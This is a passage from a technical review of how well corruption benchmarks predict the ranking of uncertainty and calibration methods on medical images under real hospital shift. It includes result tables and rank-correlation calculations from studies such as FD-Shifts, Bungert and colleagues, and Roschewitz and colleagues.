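| B | 80 | 50 | 67 | 30 | 13 |
| C | 90 | 69 | 82 | 21 | 8 |

Across the three networks, the correlation between raw accuracy under corruption and raw accuracy under natural shift is above 0.99. But effective robustness is zero for all three under both shifts, so the natural-shift order could have been predicted from the clean accuracies alone.

Laugros and colleagues measure the drop from clean accuracy, which is better but does not solve the problem. The drops in the table also have a correlation of 0.98, because networks that are already very accurate lose less accuracy. Laugros and colleagues state that their networks have comparable clean accuracies, which their method requires. But their networks range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101, and Hendrycks and Dietterich report clean error rates of 30.2 percent for a ResNet-18 and 21.0 percent for a ResNeXt-101.

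The two studies of ImageNet networks share some natural test sets. On ImageNetV2, Laugros and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.857 for the two existing benchmarks, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for an average of corruptions. On ObjectNet, the figures are at least 0.807 and −0.01. The studies used different networks and corruptions, which limits the comparison, but differences in the corruptions alone are unlikely to move a correlation from about 0.8 to zero. The adjustment for clean accuracy probably accounts for most of the conflict.

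The general quality of the networks does not fully account for these correlations. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 on video frames remained after the adjustment, so corruptions do carry some information about some natural shifts. Fog and night had low correlations even without the adjustment, although the general quality of the networks should have raised them. When Laugros and colleagues changed only the selection of corruptions, the correlation changed by several hundredths. The correlation therefore depends on the kind of shift and, to a lesser degree, on the choice of corruptions.

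Whether the adjustment is right depends on the purpose. A buyer choosing one network cares about accuracy at the new site, whether it comes from robustness or general quality, so the raw correlation is the relevant one for her. But she should compare it with the correlation from the clean test, which takes no extra work to run, and neither Laugros and colleagues nor Agnihotri and colleagues report that figure. On ImageNetV2, the clean test is close to a perfect predictor for networks with ordinary training, so a corruption benchmark can add almost nothing. Medical images may be different. In MedMNIST-C, the five networks' order on clean images has a rank agreement of only 0.5 with their order on corrupted ones, so the corruption test does provide new information. This doesn't show that the information helps predict accuracy at a hospital, and five networks are too few to settle much.

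None of the three studies measures an uncertainty score, and none uses clinical images. They bear on referral only by analogy, but the analogy is close because AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy. An ensemble could beat a single network on blurred images and again at a new hospital just by making fewer errors. To rule this out, a researcher could adapt Taori and colleagues' method by plotting AURC under shift against AURC on clean images for many models, fitting the trend, and seeing which methods beat it. That takes dozens of trained models, and a study that compares five or six uncertainty methods has too few points to fit a reliable line.

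## Studies that test the same models under corruption and under real shift

Researchers can check whether corruption tests predict the quality of uncertainty scores in hospitals only by running the same methods on corrupted images and on images with real shift. Few studies do this with medical images. The most complete is by Bungert and colleagues, who tested nine confidence scores on four biomedical image datasets, each with software corruptions and at least one real shift.

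### Four image collections and nine scores

Bungert and colleagues corrupted images with changes in brightness, blur, distortion and noise. They also produced real shifts by leaving one group of images out of the training data, such as everything from one hospital, and testing on that group.

| Images | Task | Group left out of training | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from three public datasets | Findings that all three datasets label | All of the NIH14 dataset, or all of CheXpert | Acquisition |
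| Skin lesions, from four public datasets | Benign or malignant | Images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, or from Hospital Clinic Barcelona | Acquisition |
| Skin lesions, same datasets | Benign or malignant | Keratosis-like lesions and actinic keratoses | Manifestation |
| Fluorescence microscopy of cells | Classes of the RxRx1 dataset | 10 of 51 imaging batches | Acquisition |
| Lung nodules on CT | Benign or malignant | Nodules with spiky edges, or nodules with a low texture rating | Manifestation |

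The shifts combine more changes than their names suggest. Two chest X-ray datasets differ in their patients and labeling methods as well as their scanners. In the lung task, four raters scored each nodule for malignancy from 1 to 5, and an average above 2 counts as malignant. Radiologists regard spiky edges as a sign of cancer, so leaving out the spiky nodules probably also changes how common malignancy is in the training data. Leaving out a different group also means training a different classifier, so the study compares methods rather than following one frozen network across shifts.

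Five of the nine scores are computed directly from softmax outputs. Two are the softmax confidence and entropy of an ordinary network. The other three use Monte Carlo dropout: the confidence of the averaged prediction, its entropy, and the average entropy of the individual passes (the expected entropy).

The other four need special training. ConfidNet adds a component to the classifier that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeepGamblers adds an extra output, called the reservation, to which the network can assign probability when the class is uncertain. The study uses the reservation and the softmax confidence of a DeepGamblers network with dropout as separate scores. The method of DeVries and Taylor trains the network to output a confidence value alongside its prediction.

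### The published results

The table gives the AURC in percent (lower is better), averaged over three training runs. The corruption columns average over all corruption types and intensities, and each real-shift column averages over all held-out groups for that kind of shift.

| Score | X-ray, corrupted | X-ray, acquisition | Skin, corrupted | Skin, acquisition | Skin, manifestation | Cells, corrupted | Cells, acquisition | Lung, corrupted | Lung, manifestation |
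|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 18.6 | 23.1 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | 8.18 | 12.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 18.9 | 23.6 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 8.18 | 12.1 |
| Dropout, confidence | 17.9 | 22.1 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 7.13 | 11.5 |
| Dropout, entropy | 18.2 | 22.7 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 57.2 | 32.1 | 7.13 | 11.5 |
| Dropout, expected entropy | 18.2 | 22.7 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 57.2 | 32.1 | 7.16 | 11.9 |
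| ConfidNet | 18.5 | 22.8 | 0.979 | 0.806 | 51.1 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 7.50 | 15.7 |
| DeepGamblers, confidence | 19.0 | 24.4 | 0.893 | 0.787 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 33.2 | 9.04 | 12.9 |
| DeepGamblers, reservation | 26.5 | 32.8 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 8.95 | 15.0 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 18.4 | 23.5 | 1.08 | 0.882 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 51.4 | 9.41 | 20.2 |

Results under corruption are a poor guide to how much worse the scores do under real shift. On chest X-rays and lung nodules, every score does worse under real shift than under corruption. The reverse is true for cell images and for skin lesions from a held-out clinic. The largest gap is on unfamiliar skin lesions, where softmax confidence has an AURC of 49.3 percent, 54 times its value on corrupted images. In a two-class task, that is about as many errors among the retained cases as random guessing would give. A hospital could not have foreseen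 this from the corruption results, most of which are below 1 percent.

Bungert and colleagues found that no score from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts, although dropout improved softmax confidence on average. They concluded that none of the systems was reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

### Rank agreement between the columns

The order of the methods is a separate question that can be answered from the published table. Bungert and colleagues do not report the rank agreements in this part, which are calculated from that table.

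Tied scores need some care. Methods with the same value share the average of the places they occupy, and the short formula for Spearman's correlation no longer holds exactly. The general version is

$$\rho = \frac{S_x + S_y - \sum_j d_j^2}{2\sqrt{S_x S_y}} ,$$

where $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sums of squared distances of each list of ranks from its mean. For nine methods without ties both are 60.

In the skin-lesion columns, for example, the five softmax scores tie for places 2 to 6 on corrupted images, so each has rank 4. On the unfamiliar lesions, they tie for places 3 to 7, so each has rank 5.

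| Score | Rank, corrupted | Rank, manifestation | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGamblers, confidence | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Five softmax scores | 4 | 5 | 1 each |
| ConfidNet | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 8 | 1 | 49 |
| DeepGamblers, reservation | 9 | 2 | 49 |

The squared rank differences add up to 156. The five-way tie lowers $S_x$ and $S_y$ from 60 to 50 each, so $\rho = (50 + 50 - 156)/100 = -0.56$. The two models that score worst on corrupted images score best on the unfamiliar lesions.

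The next table does the same for all five pairs of columns. It also gives the agreement between the real shift and the ordinary test on unaltered images, which is the baseline a corruption test has to exceed.

| Images and real shift | Agreement with corruption test | Agreement with unaltered test | Place of the corruption winner under real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, acquisition | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1st |
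| Skin, acquisition | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1st |
| Cells, acquisition | 0.16 | 0.10 | 6th |
| Lung, manifestation | 0.81 | −0.51 | 1st (tied) |
| Skin, manifestation | −0.56 | −0.28 | 8th |

These results are more favorable to corruption tests than those from the studies of everyday photographs. In four of the five comparisons, results on corrupted images agreed more closely with results under real shift than results on unaltered images did, and the difference is large for lung nodules. DeepGamblers confidence had the best AURC on unaltered lung images, at 3.97 percent, but ranked eighth on corrupted images and sixth on the unfamiliar nodules.

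A developer who picked the score that won each corruption test would have had the best score under real shift in three of five cases. The other two picks were modestly worse than the best, with an AURC of 33.2 percent against 31.8 on the cell images and 50.1 against 45.5 on the unfamiliar skin lesions. However, always using softmax confidence with dropout would have done about as well without any corruption tests. It matches the corruption winner on chest X-rays and lung nodules, is better on the cells and the unfamiliar skin lesions, and is 0.012 points worse on the held-out skin clinics, though a developer could not have known beforehand that it would do so well.

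### How far to trust these figures

Some of the nine scores are redundant. Softmax confidence and entropy are equivalent on the two-class tasks, and on skin lesions all five softmax scores have the same AURC to three digits in every column, so dropout apparently changed almost nothing in that network. Counting those five as one leaves five entries for the skin task, with rank agreements of 1.00 for the held-out clinics and −0.60 for the unfamiliar lesions. The conclusion still holds, but it rests on very little data.

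Two unrelated rankings of nine methods will have a $\rho$ of 0.60 or more about one time in twenty, and the overlap between these nine methods makes such chance correlations more likely. The values of 0.81 and above probably reflect a real relation, but 0.16 and −0.56 are compatible with none. The skin result is therefore weak evidence that corruption tests rank methods misleadingly, and better evidence that their rankings are uninformative about real shift.

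Many of the gaps between ranks are also small. On the held-out chest X-ray datasets, eight of the nine scores lie between 22.1 and 24.4 percent. On the held-out skin clinics, the first- and seventh-ranked scores differ by 0.019 points. Each score is an average of three runs, and another three runs could change some of the ranks.

RxRx1 contains images of cells from laboratory experiments, and its shift is a change of experimental batch. This is a fair model of a change in staining or equipment, but it involves no patients, so RxRx1 is not clinical evidence. Without it, the evidence on acquisition shift comes from two datasets, and the results on both agree strongly with those of the corruption test. Manifestation shift also has two clinical datasets, but the results on those two conflict with each other.

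In the skin-lesion table, the method of DeVries and Taylor ranks eighth of nine under acquisition shift, averaged over two clinics. It beat every other score when Memorial Sloan Kettering was the held-out site, but fell behind when Barcelona was. The corruption average also ranks it eighth, which would mislead a team in New York but not one in Barcelona.

The average over corruptions hides similar splits. On chest X-rays, dropout made every score worse on darkened images and better on brightened ones. On lung nodules, another DeepGamblers variant, the reservation with dropout, ranked first on brightened and darkened images and last on noisy ones. It also ranked first on the spiky nodules but fell behind on those with low texture ratings. One family of corruptions would therefore have identified the best method for the spiky nodules, but a developer could not have known beforehand which family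 to rely on.

Pooling cases from several hospitals can also create a reversal that is absent at the individual hospitals. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) compares two scores for finding bad organ outlines, one based on the shape of the outline and one on features from a large pretrained network. It measures them by excess AURC, which is AURC minus the best attainable value, so lower is better. When the researchers pooled all the cases, the shape score did better on prostate scans from hospitals with different scanning protocols (1.4 against 3.8), while the pretrained network's score did better on brain scans of the hippocampus with a change of population (2.2 against 2.9). When they ranked cases within each hospital, they could not tell the two scores apart on either task.

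The likely reason is that hospitals differ in difficulty. In the prostate data, the average Dice score was 18.0 percent at one site and 89.0 percent at another, so an uncertainty score can do well on the pooled cases just by marking those from the harder site as uncertain. That does not help a clinician at that site choose among the cases there. Bungert and colleagues averaged results over held-out groups rather than pooling them, so this problem probably does not affect their table much, though each held-out dataset may itself combine several sources.

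### Segmentation of kidneys, brains and abdominal organs

*Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert, 2024) compares four methods that label every point of a three-dimensional scan: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of 20 networks, and cyclical stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The last method trains one network in a single long run, adding random noise to the weight updates. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, so the network repeatedly leaves one solution and settles into another, and the method saves a copy at the end of each cycle. Averaging 20 of these copies is meant to give the variety of an ensemble without training 20 separate networks.

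The study used a different task for each kind of shift. For kidney tumours, the researchers corrupted CT scans by filling randomly placed rectangles with zeros. For abdominal organs, they trained on CT and tested on MRI, which they call a natural shift. They trained separate models for the two tasks, using 200 CT scans for the kidneys and 180 for the abdomen. The table gives the ECE, with ranks in brackets.

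| Method | Kidney CT, blanked rectangles | Abdomen, from CT to MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclical Monte Carlo | 0.0034 (1) | 0.059 (3) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.022 (2) | 0.056 (1) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.029 (3) | 0.058 (2) |
| Single network | 0.041 (4) | 0.064 (4) |

Cyclical Monte Carlo was more than six times better calibrated than the runner-up on the corrupted kidney scans, but all four methods had almost the same calibration error on the MRI scans. The rank agreement between the two tests, calculated from the published values, is 0.4. With a dropout rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, dropout has an ECE of 0.062 on the MRI scans and drops to third, and the agreement rises to 0.8. Javanbakhat and colleagues chose 0.05 for the abdomen because it improved calibration, although it gave slightly worse outlines on ordinary CT (a Dice score of 0.863 against 0.872). Because the ranking covers only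 four methods, changing one dropout rate can make the corruption results appear to be either a fair or a good predictor of the MRI results.

The best method also depended on the corruption. On MRI scans of the hippocampus, dropout had the best ECE under severe blur. When the researchers rotated the scans, cyclical Monte Carlo had the best ECE, and the ensemble was worse than both methods on every calibration measure. A developer who tested on blur would have chosen dropout, and one who tested on rotation or blanked rectangles would have chosen cyclical Monte Carlo. But the ensemble came first under the natural shift, on abdominal MRI scans.

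Javanbakhat and colleagues still prefer cyclical Monte Carlo because its average entropy rose most consistently when the scans changed. Such a rise is desirable, but it does not test referral. A method's entropy could rise on every point of a shifted scan, whether the prediction there was right or wrong, and be useless for finding the errors. On the abdominal MRI scans, none of the methods gave high entropy, although all of them had become much less accurate.

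The organ, the training data and the type of shift all change between the two columns, so the different order may have nothing to do with corruption. The shift from CT to MRI is also far bigger than a change of scanner. Hospitals know which machine made a scan, so they would not normally send MRI scans to a CT model.

### Everyday pictures and a held-out hospital

The Bungert study takes its design from FD-Shifts, an earlier benchmark by the same group. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues used FD-Shifts to compare scores from several research communities that had rarely tested against each other. Some of those communities had judged scores by how well they spot unusual images. Jaeger and colleagues argue that scores meant to catch a classifier's mistakes should be judged by how well they catch them, because a classifier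 may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

FD-Shifts applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also includes a real hospital shift in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a hospital not used in training. No dataset in the benchmark has both kinds of shift, so any comparison between them is also a comparison between everyday pictures and tissue images. The researchers tested a convolutional network (the standard design for images before transformers) and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives a selection of AURC values, converted to percent.

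| Network and score | Camelyon17, training hospitals | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Camelyon17, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax confidence | 1.01 | 28.9 | 14.3 |
| Convolutional, dropout confidence | 0.69 | 26.9 | 15.1 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 0.50 | 29.0 | 13.2 |
| Convolutional, DeepGamblers confidence | 0.43 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional, DeepGamblers reservation | 0.41 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
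| Convolutional, DeVries and Taylor | 3.38 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.009 | 6.9 | 6.25 |
| Transformer, dropout confidence | 0.005 | 9.1 | 30.4 |

With the convolutional network, DeepGamblers confidence ranked first of 12 scores on corrupted CIFAR-100 but 11th at the held-out hospital, where its AURC was almost twice that of plain softmax confidence. ConfidNet ranked eighth on corrupted CIFAR-100 and first at the hospital. Across all 12 scores, the rank correlation between corrupted CIFAR-100 and the hospital, calculated from the published values, is −0.11. With corrupted CIFAR-10, it is −0.12.

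The result for the transformer is the opposite. Over its nine scores, the agreement between corrupted images and the held-out hospital is 0.93 for CIFAR-100 and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. Most of this agreement comes from dropout, which made the transformer worse on corrupted images and much worse at the held-out hospital, so the five scores that use dropout rank last in both settings. Testing on tissue from the training hospitals did not reveal this problem, since dropout gave the lowest AURC there. The agreement between that test and the held-out hospital is −0.39.

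Whether corrupted images predicted the ranking at the hospital therefore depended on which network produced the scores, even though the corruptions and the hospital were the same. Results on Camelyon17 also varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues ran the convolutional network ten times on it instead of the usual five.

The benchmark also includes mutual information, which in theory should improve relative to expected entropy under shift. At the held-out hospital, mutual information had a worse AURC than expected entropy with the convolutional network (16.4 versus 15.1 percent) and also did worse with the transformer. It did worse with both networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 too. Corruption and real shift therefore gave the same ranking of the two measures, and the theory did not help predict it.

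Numerical precision can change such rankings. Computers usually store softmax values in 32 bits, which rounds very confident predictions to exactly 1 and loses the order among them. On CIFAR-10 with the transformer, this rounding raised the AURC of softmax confidence from 0.095 to 0.348 percent, but it made almost no difference on Camelyon17. A team using 32 bits could therefore mistake a rounding effect for an effect of the shift when it compares softmax confidence across datasets. Jaeger and colleagues recommend calculating softmax in 64 bits or applying temperature scaling first.

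### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also use both corrupted CIFAR-10 and the held-out hospital of Camelyon17. Their interest is in why a classifier that refers uncertain cases falls short of the best that its accuracy allows. If a classifier gets a share $a$ of all cases right and retains a share $c$, a perfect ranking would put every correct prediction ahead of every error. The accuracy on retained cases would then be

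$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The selective classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the difference between the accuracy a perfect ranking would give on the retained cases and the classifier's actual accuracy on them. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 percent of all cases and retains 90 percent of them. With a perfect ranking, it would be right on 88.9 percent of the retained cases. If it is right on 85 percent, the gap is 3.9 points. The gap averaged over all values of $c$ is the excess AURC.

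Rabanser and Papernot show that the measured gap cannot exceed a sum of five terms:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \le B + L + R + S + M .$$

The Bayes term $B$ covers cases that are ambiguous for anyone, and the approximation term $L$ covers the limits of the network. The ranking term $R$ is the accuracy lost by retaining the wrong cases. The statistical term $S$ comes from having a finite test set, and $M$ covers the rest, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift. The proof compares the accuracy on the retained cases with the accuracy that the best possible choice of cases would give, then adds an allowance for sampling error.

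For the shift part, they give an upper limit on the gap based on the distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference in average value that any function from a given class can show between the two. They infer from this that larger shifts lead to wider gaps, but the inequality only limits how wide the gap can get, so a large shift may hardly widen it. The inequality also reduces a shift to one number, so a blur and a new hospital could be equally far from the training data and still disturb the ranking in different ways.

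In their experiments, accuracy on retained cases fell further below the ideal as the corruption of CIFAR-10 became more severe, and the gap was also wider at the held-out hospital. Both kinds of shift therefore damaged the ranking of cases as well as the classifier's accuracy, which AURC alone would not have shown. But the two experiments use different images, and the main results do not rank the uncertainty methods under either shift. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, ensembles reduced the gap most, and temperature scaling improved calibration without closing the gap. The study shows that a corruption test can reveal a problem that also appears at a new hospital, but not that the test can identify the method least affected.

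### Recent studies with one kind of shift or both

Among work from 2026, *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing corruption with real shift. Le, Tran and Le trained networks to outline brain tumours on one of two patient collections, BraTS and UTSW, and tested them on the other, in both directions. They also applied four corruptions (a gradual change of brightness across the scan, gamma correction, noise and low resolution) at two severities to the BraTS test scans. Their detector replaces the network's internal statistics for a scan with those of training scans and measures how much the tumour outline moves. They count a case as a failure if its outline is among the worst 20 percent in that test.

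The main comparison table covers only the real collections. The eight synthetic shifts appear in a plot of how many failures a reviewer would catch, so readers cannot calculate the rank agreement between corruption and real shift. Le and colleagues treat the synthetic results as supporting evidence because altered copies of the same scans are not new patients.

What their table does allow is a comparison of one real shift with another. The values are AUCs for separating failures from good outlines.

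| Detector | BraTS to UTSW | UTSW to BraTS |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.807 | 0.760 |
| Disagreement between altered copies of the scan | 0.893 | 0.790 |
| Disagreement between three networks | 0.899 | 0.808 |
| Replaced statistics | 0.893 | 0.842 |
| Replaced statistics and entropy | 0.895 | 0.826 |

The rank agreement between the two directions is 0.46. Entropy is last both times, and the order of the other four changes. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so some of the changes are probably noise. This result still helps in interpreting the earlier figures. Since two real shifts between the same pair of collections agree only this well, a corruption test is unlikely to agree perfectly with either, and a rank agreement of 0.4 or 0.5 may be about as good as a second real site would give.

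Most other recent work tests one side of the question. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared uncertainty methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. The test images come from the same public collections as the training images, so the study covers variation among diseases and networks more than shift to new hospitals. The ranking of the methods was still unstable. With one network, averaging predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph cut the ECE for glaucoma from 0.171 to 0.059 but raised it for diabetic retinopathy from 0.045 to 0.063. With a network trained on 1.6 million retinal photographs, the same technique lowered the AUC for age-related macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810. The results of a corruption test on one eye disease may therefore not apply to another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors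 at a new hospital?* (2026) addresses shift between hospitals, using AURC and related measures to evaluate scores that flag a classifier's errors.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests an ensemble of three networks on 271 brain scans under synthetic corruption. Disagreement between the networks rose by about 31 percent under severe blur and 23 percent under a severe change in brightness across the scan, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. This is a good reason to use ensembles to flag blurred scans. However, as the corruption grew, the disagreement became worse at showing where in the scan the errors were. The paper accurately describes the corruptions as a controlled stand-in for acquisition shift.

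*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports results that cast doubt on reading severity levels as a scale of difficulty. Mild noise and blur cut the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517 and the uncertainty score's AUC for finding wrong pixels from 0.765 to 0.648. Strong corruption cut the Dice score further, to 0.186, but the AUC, at 0.655, was no lower than under mild corruption. An average over severities would produce a number that describes neither a mildly corrupted scan nor a strongly corrupted one.

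*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) studies the outlines of surgical instruments in video under what its title calls acquisition degradation, a term that can mislead because the degradation is produced by software. The shifted test set consists of 825 ordinary frames, each altered in six ways at five severities, for 24,750 frames in all. In the most demanding test, an error detector is trained on five of the corruptions and tested on the sixth. This is a sensible safeguard against training on the test, and stricter than many benchmarks apply, but the sixth corruption also comes from software, and the surgical camera never changes.

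## Methods that did well on corruption benchmarks, retested on hospital data

Several uncertainty methods became known for doing well on corrupted everyday pictures before they were widely tested on hospital images. The later hospital retests cover more methods and far more images than the studies that ran both corruption and hospital tests. But they allow only a looser comparison, because the networks, the training recipes and sometimes the measures changed between the corruption benchmark and the hospital.

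In the broadest retest, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, each with a real shift between training and test images. Four tasks are medical, and the other four use everyday photographs, drawings or wildlife camera pictures.

| Task | Training images | Test images with a real shift |
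|---|---|---|
| Breast density on mammograms, 4 classes | 169,758 from one scanner model | Five other scanners and a second image type from the same scanner, 498 to 108,369 images each |
| Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | 129,732 from CheXpert | 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR |
| Diabetic retinopathy, 5 grades | 35,126 from the United States | 1,744 from France and 3,662 from India |
| Cancer in tissue images (Camelyon17) | 272,192 from three hospitals | 34,904 and 85,054 from two other hospitals |

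The mammography task comes closest to a pure acquisition shift, although different machines may also have served different patients. In the chest X-ray and retinal photograph tasks, the equipment, patients and frequency of disease change together. Roschewitz and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but not AURC, so their results apply directly to calibration but only partly to referral.

### Energy-based and density-aware calibration

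Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, extends temperature scaling by giving each image its own temperature. It starts from the energy of the raw outputs $z$,

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c},$$

which is strongly negative when at least one class has a large output. Raw outputs of 5 and 0 give an energy of −5.01, and outputs of 0.5 and 0 give −0.97. The developer fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of validation images that the network classified correctly. A second curve, $P_2$, covers the energies of the misclassified validation images together with some images that have nothing to do with the task. The temperature for a new image is then

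$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z)),$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary temperature and the developer chooses the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels. With positive weights, an image whose energy is typical of correct predictions gets a lower temperature and therefore more confidence. An image whose energy is typical of errors gets less.

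Density-aware calibration also adjusts the temperature for each image, but bases the adjustment on how far the image's internal features, at several layers of the network, are from those of the nearest known images. It can be added to other calibrators. On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, Kim and Kwon's method beat a wide range of alternatives, and it did best when combined with density-aware calibration.

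Roschewitz and colleagues considered that comparison unfair because only energy-based calibration had access to unrelated images. They therefore added the same images, photographs of textures, to the calibration set for the other calibrators, and gave each one a label that split the probability equally among the classes. About one texture photograph for every ten validation images worked well for most calibrators and datasets, which means roughly 1,070 for the retinal task.

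When it used texture images, plain temperature scaling was at least as good as energy-based calibration under real shift, and it was the most consistent calibrator across the datasets. For networks trained from scratch, calibrators that used the textures differed significantly from those that did not, but did not differ significantly from one another. The textures also helped on medical tasks, even though they look nothing like mammograms.

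The density-aware add-on substantially improved calibration on the mammograms and changed it little on the chest X-rays. On the tissue images, it worsened calibration under shift when paired with energy-based calibration, the combination that had done best on the corruption benchmarks. It also did so when paired with a method that combines temperature scaling with isotonic regression (a rising step function from confidence to accuracy).

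The corruption ranking did not hold on hospital data, but the reason is unclear. Roschewitz and colleagues did not rerun the corruption benchmarks with textures for every method. If they had, temperature scaling with textures might have matched energy-based calibration on CIFAR-10-C too. The old ranking would then reflect an uneven comparison more than a difference between corruption and real shift.

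The averages also deserve some caution because the significance test used each model's mean calibration error over the available test sets, so the mammography set with 498 images counted as much as the one with 108,369. The ECE is also less reliable on small sets because it sorts the images into bins, and each bin then holds fewer images.

### How unrelated images change the temperature

An invented example shows why photographs of textures can help. A two-class network gives its predicted class a raw output 4 points above the other class on every image, and it is right on 95 of 100 validation images. Ordinary temperature scaling picks a temperature of 1.36, which sets the confidence to 0.95, the same as the accuracy. The developer then adds ten texture photographs to the validation set, and the network's outputs show the same 4-point gap on them. Their labels are split evenly between the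 two classes, so the best-fitting confidence falls to (95 + 5)/110, or 0.91, and the temperature rises to 1.74.

If the network is right 88 percent of the time at a new hospital, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks from 7 points to 3, but on the source data the gap grows from 0 to 4. Roschewitz and colleagues saw the same trade-off on five of the eight datasets, including the retinal, chest X-ray and tissue tasks.

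The single temperature in the example does not recognise unfamiliar images. It lowers the confidence on every image, which helps when the network is overconfident at the new hospital and would hurt if it were not. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the order of the cases stays the same for a single network on the two-class tasks (chest X-rays and tissue images). Energy-based calibration can reorder cases because it gives each image its own temperature. Measuring AURC at a new hospital would show whether the reordering is useful there.

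Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number (0.975 in a two-class task at the strength Roschewitz and colleagues used). Entropy regularisation rewards less extreme predictions. Neither was reliable alone, but using both without calibration afterwards gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. With a calibrator applied after training, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

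### Ensembles and pretrained networks

Deep ensembles did best in most of the corruption comparisons by Ovadia and colleagues, and they kept their calibration advantage on real shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles from three models drawn at random from their pool of trained classifiers. Under shift, these ensembles were better calibrated than single models, whichever calibrator was used. The gain was clearer in the Brier score, which also reflects the ensembles' higher accuracy.

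Calibration worked differently for ensembles, however. On shifted data, scaling each network's temperature before averaging gave a lower calibration error than scaling the averaged output, but on source data the reverse was often true. The textures had helped single networks but often made ensembles worse, including under shift on the retinal, mammography and tissue tasks. Averaging already lowers confidence when the members disagree, so lowering it further with the textures probably pushes the ensemble's confidence below its accuracy. A developer who chose the best calibrator for one network and then built an ensemble from copies of that network could therefore end up with a calibrator that doesn't suit it.

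Fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on general collections of images and then adapted to a task, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the calibrator applied afterward. A comparison of pretrained and from-scratch versions of the same transformer showed that the advantage came from pretraining rather than size. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member, gave the best results overall.

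### Retinal photographs from the United States and India

The RETINA benchmark tests referral directly. Band and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where the equipment and population were different. They ran no corruption test, but their results show how well a ranking of methods from one country holds in another, and how methods that had done well on corruptions elsewhere performed on these photographs.

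The study compared six methods, each as a single network and as an ensemble of three: an ordinary network, dropout, standard variational inference and three less common variants of variational inference. Radial variational inference draws the random weights in a way that makes training less noisy. Rank-1 variational inference randomises only a small set of multipliers on otherwise fixed weights. Function-space variational inference compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights, and in this study it randomised only the last layer.

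Before any referral, all 12 methods had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Britain's National Health Service recommends a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 80 percent for such systems. Nearly all the methods reached both on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout methods did on the American ones. These figures alone would have given a clinic no reason to worry about the Indian photographs.

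The problem appeared in the referral results. The table gives the AUC, in percent, on the retained cases before any referral and after referral of the most uncertain 70 percent of photographs.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 67.4 |
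| Dropout ensemble | 92.5 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 62.3 |
| Variational inference | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| Variational ensemble | 85.4 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.5 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 92.4 |

On the American photographs, referring uncertain cases improved every method's performance on the remaining ones. On the Indian photographs, the single network's performance fell almost to chance. The dropout ensemble, which did best on the American photographs, lost about 32 points, while standard variational inference, which was among the weakest there, improved.

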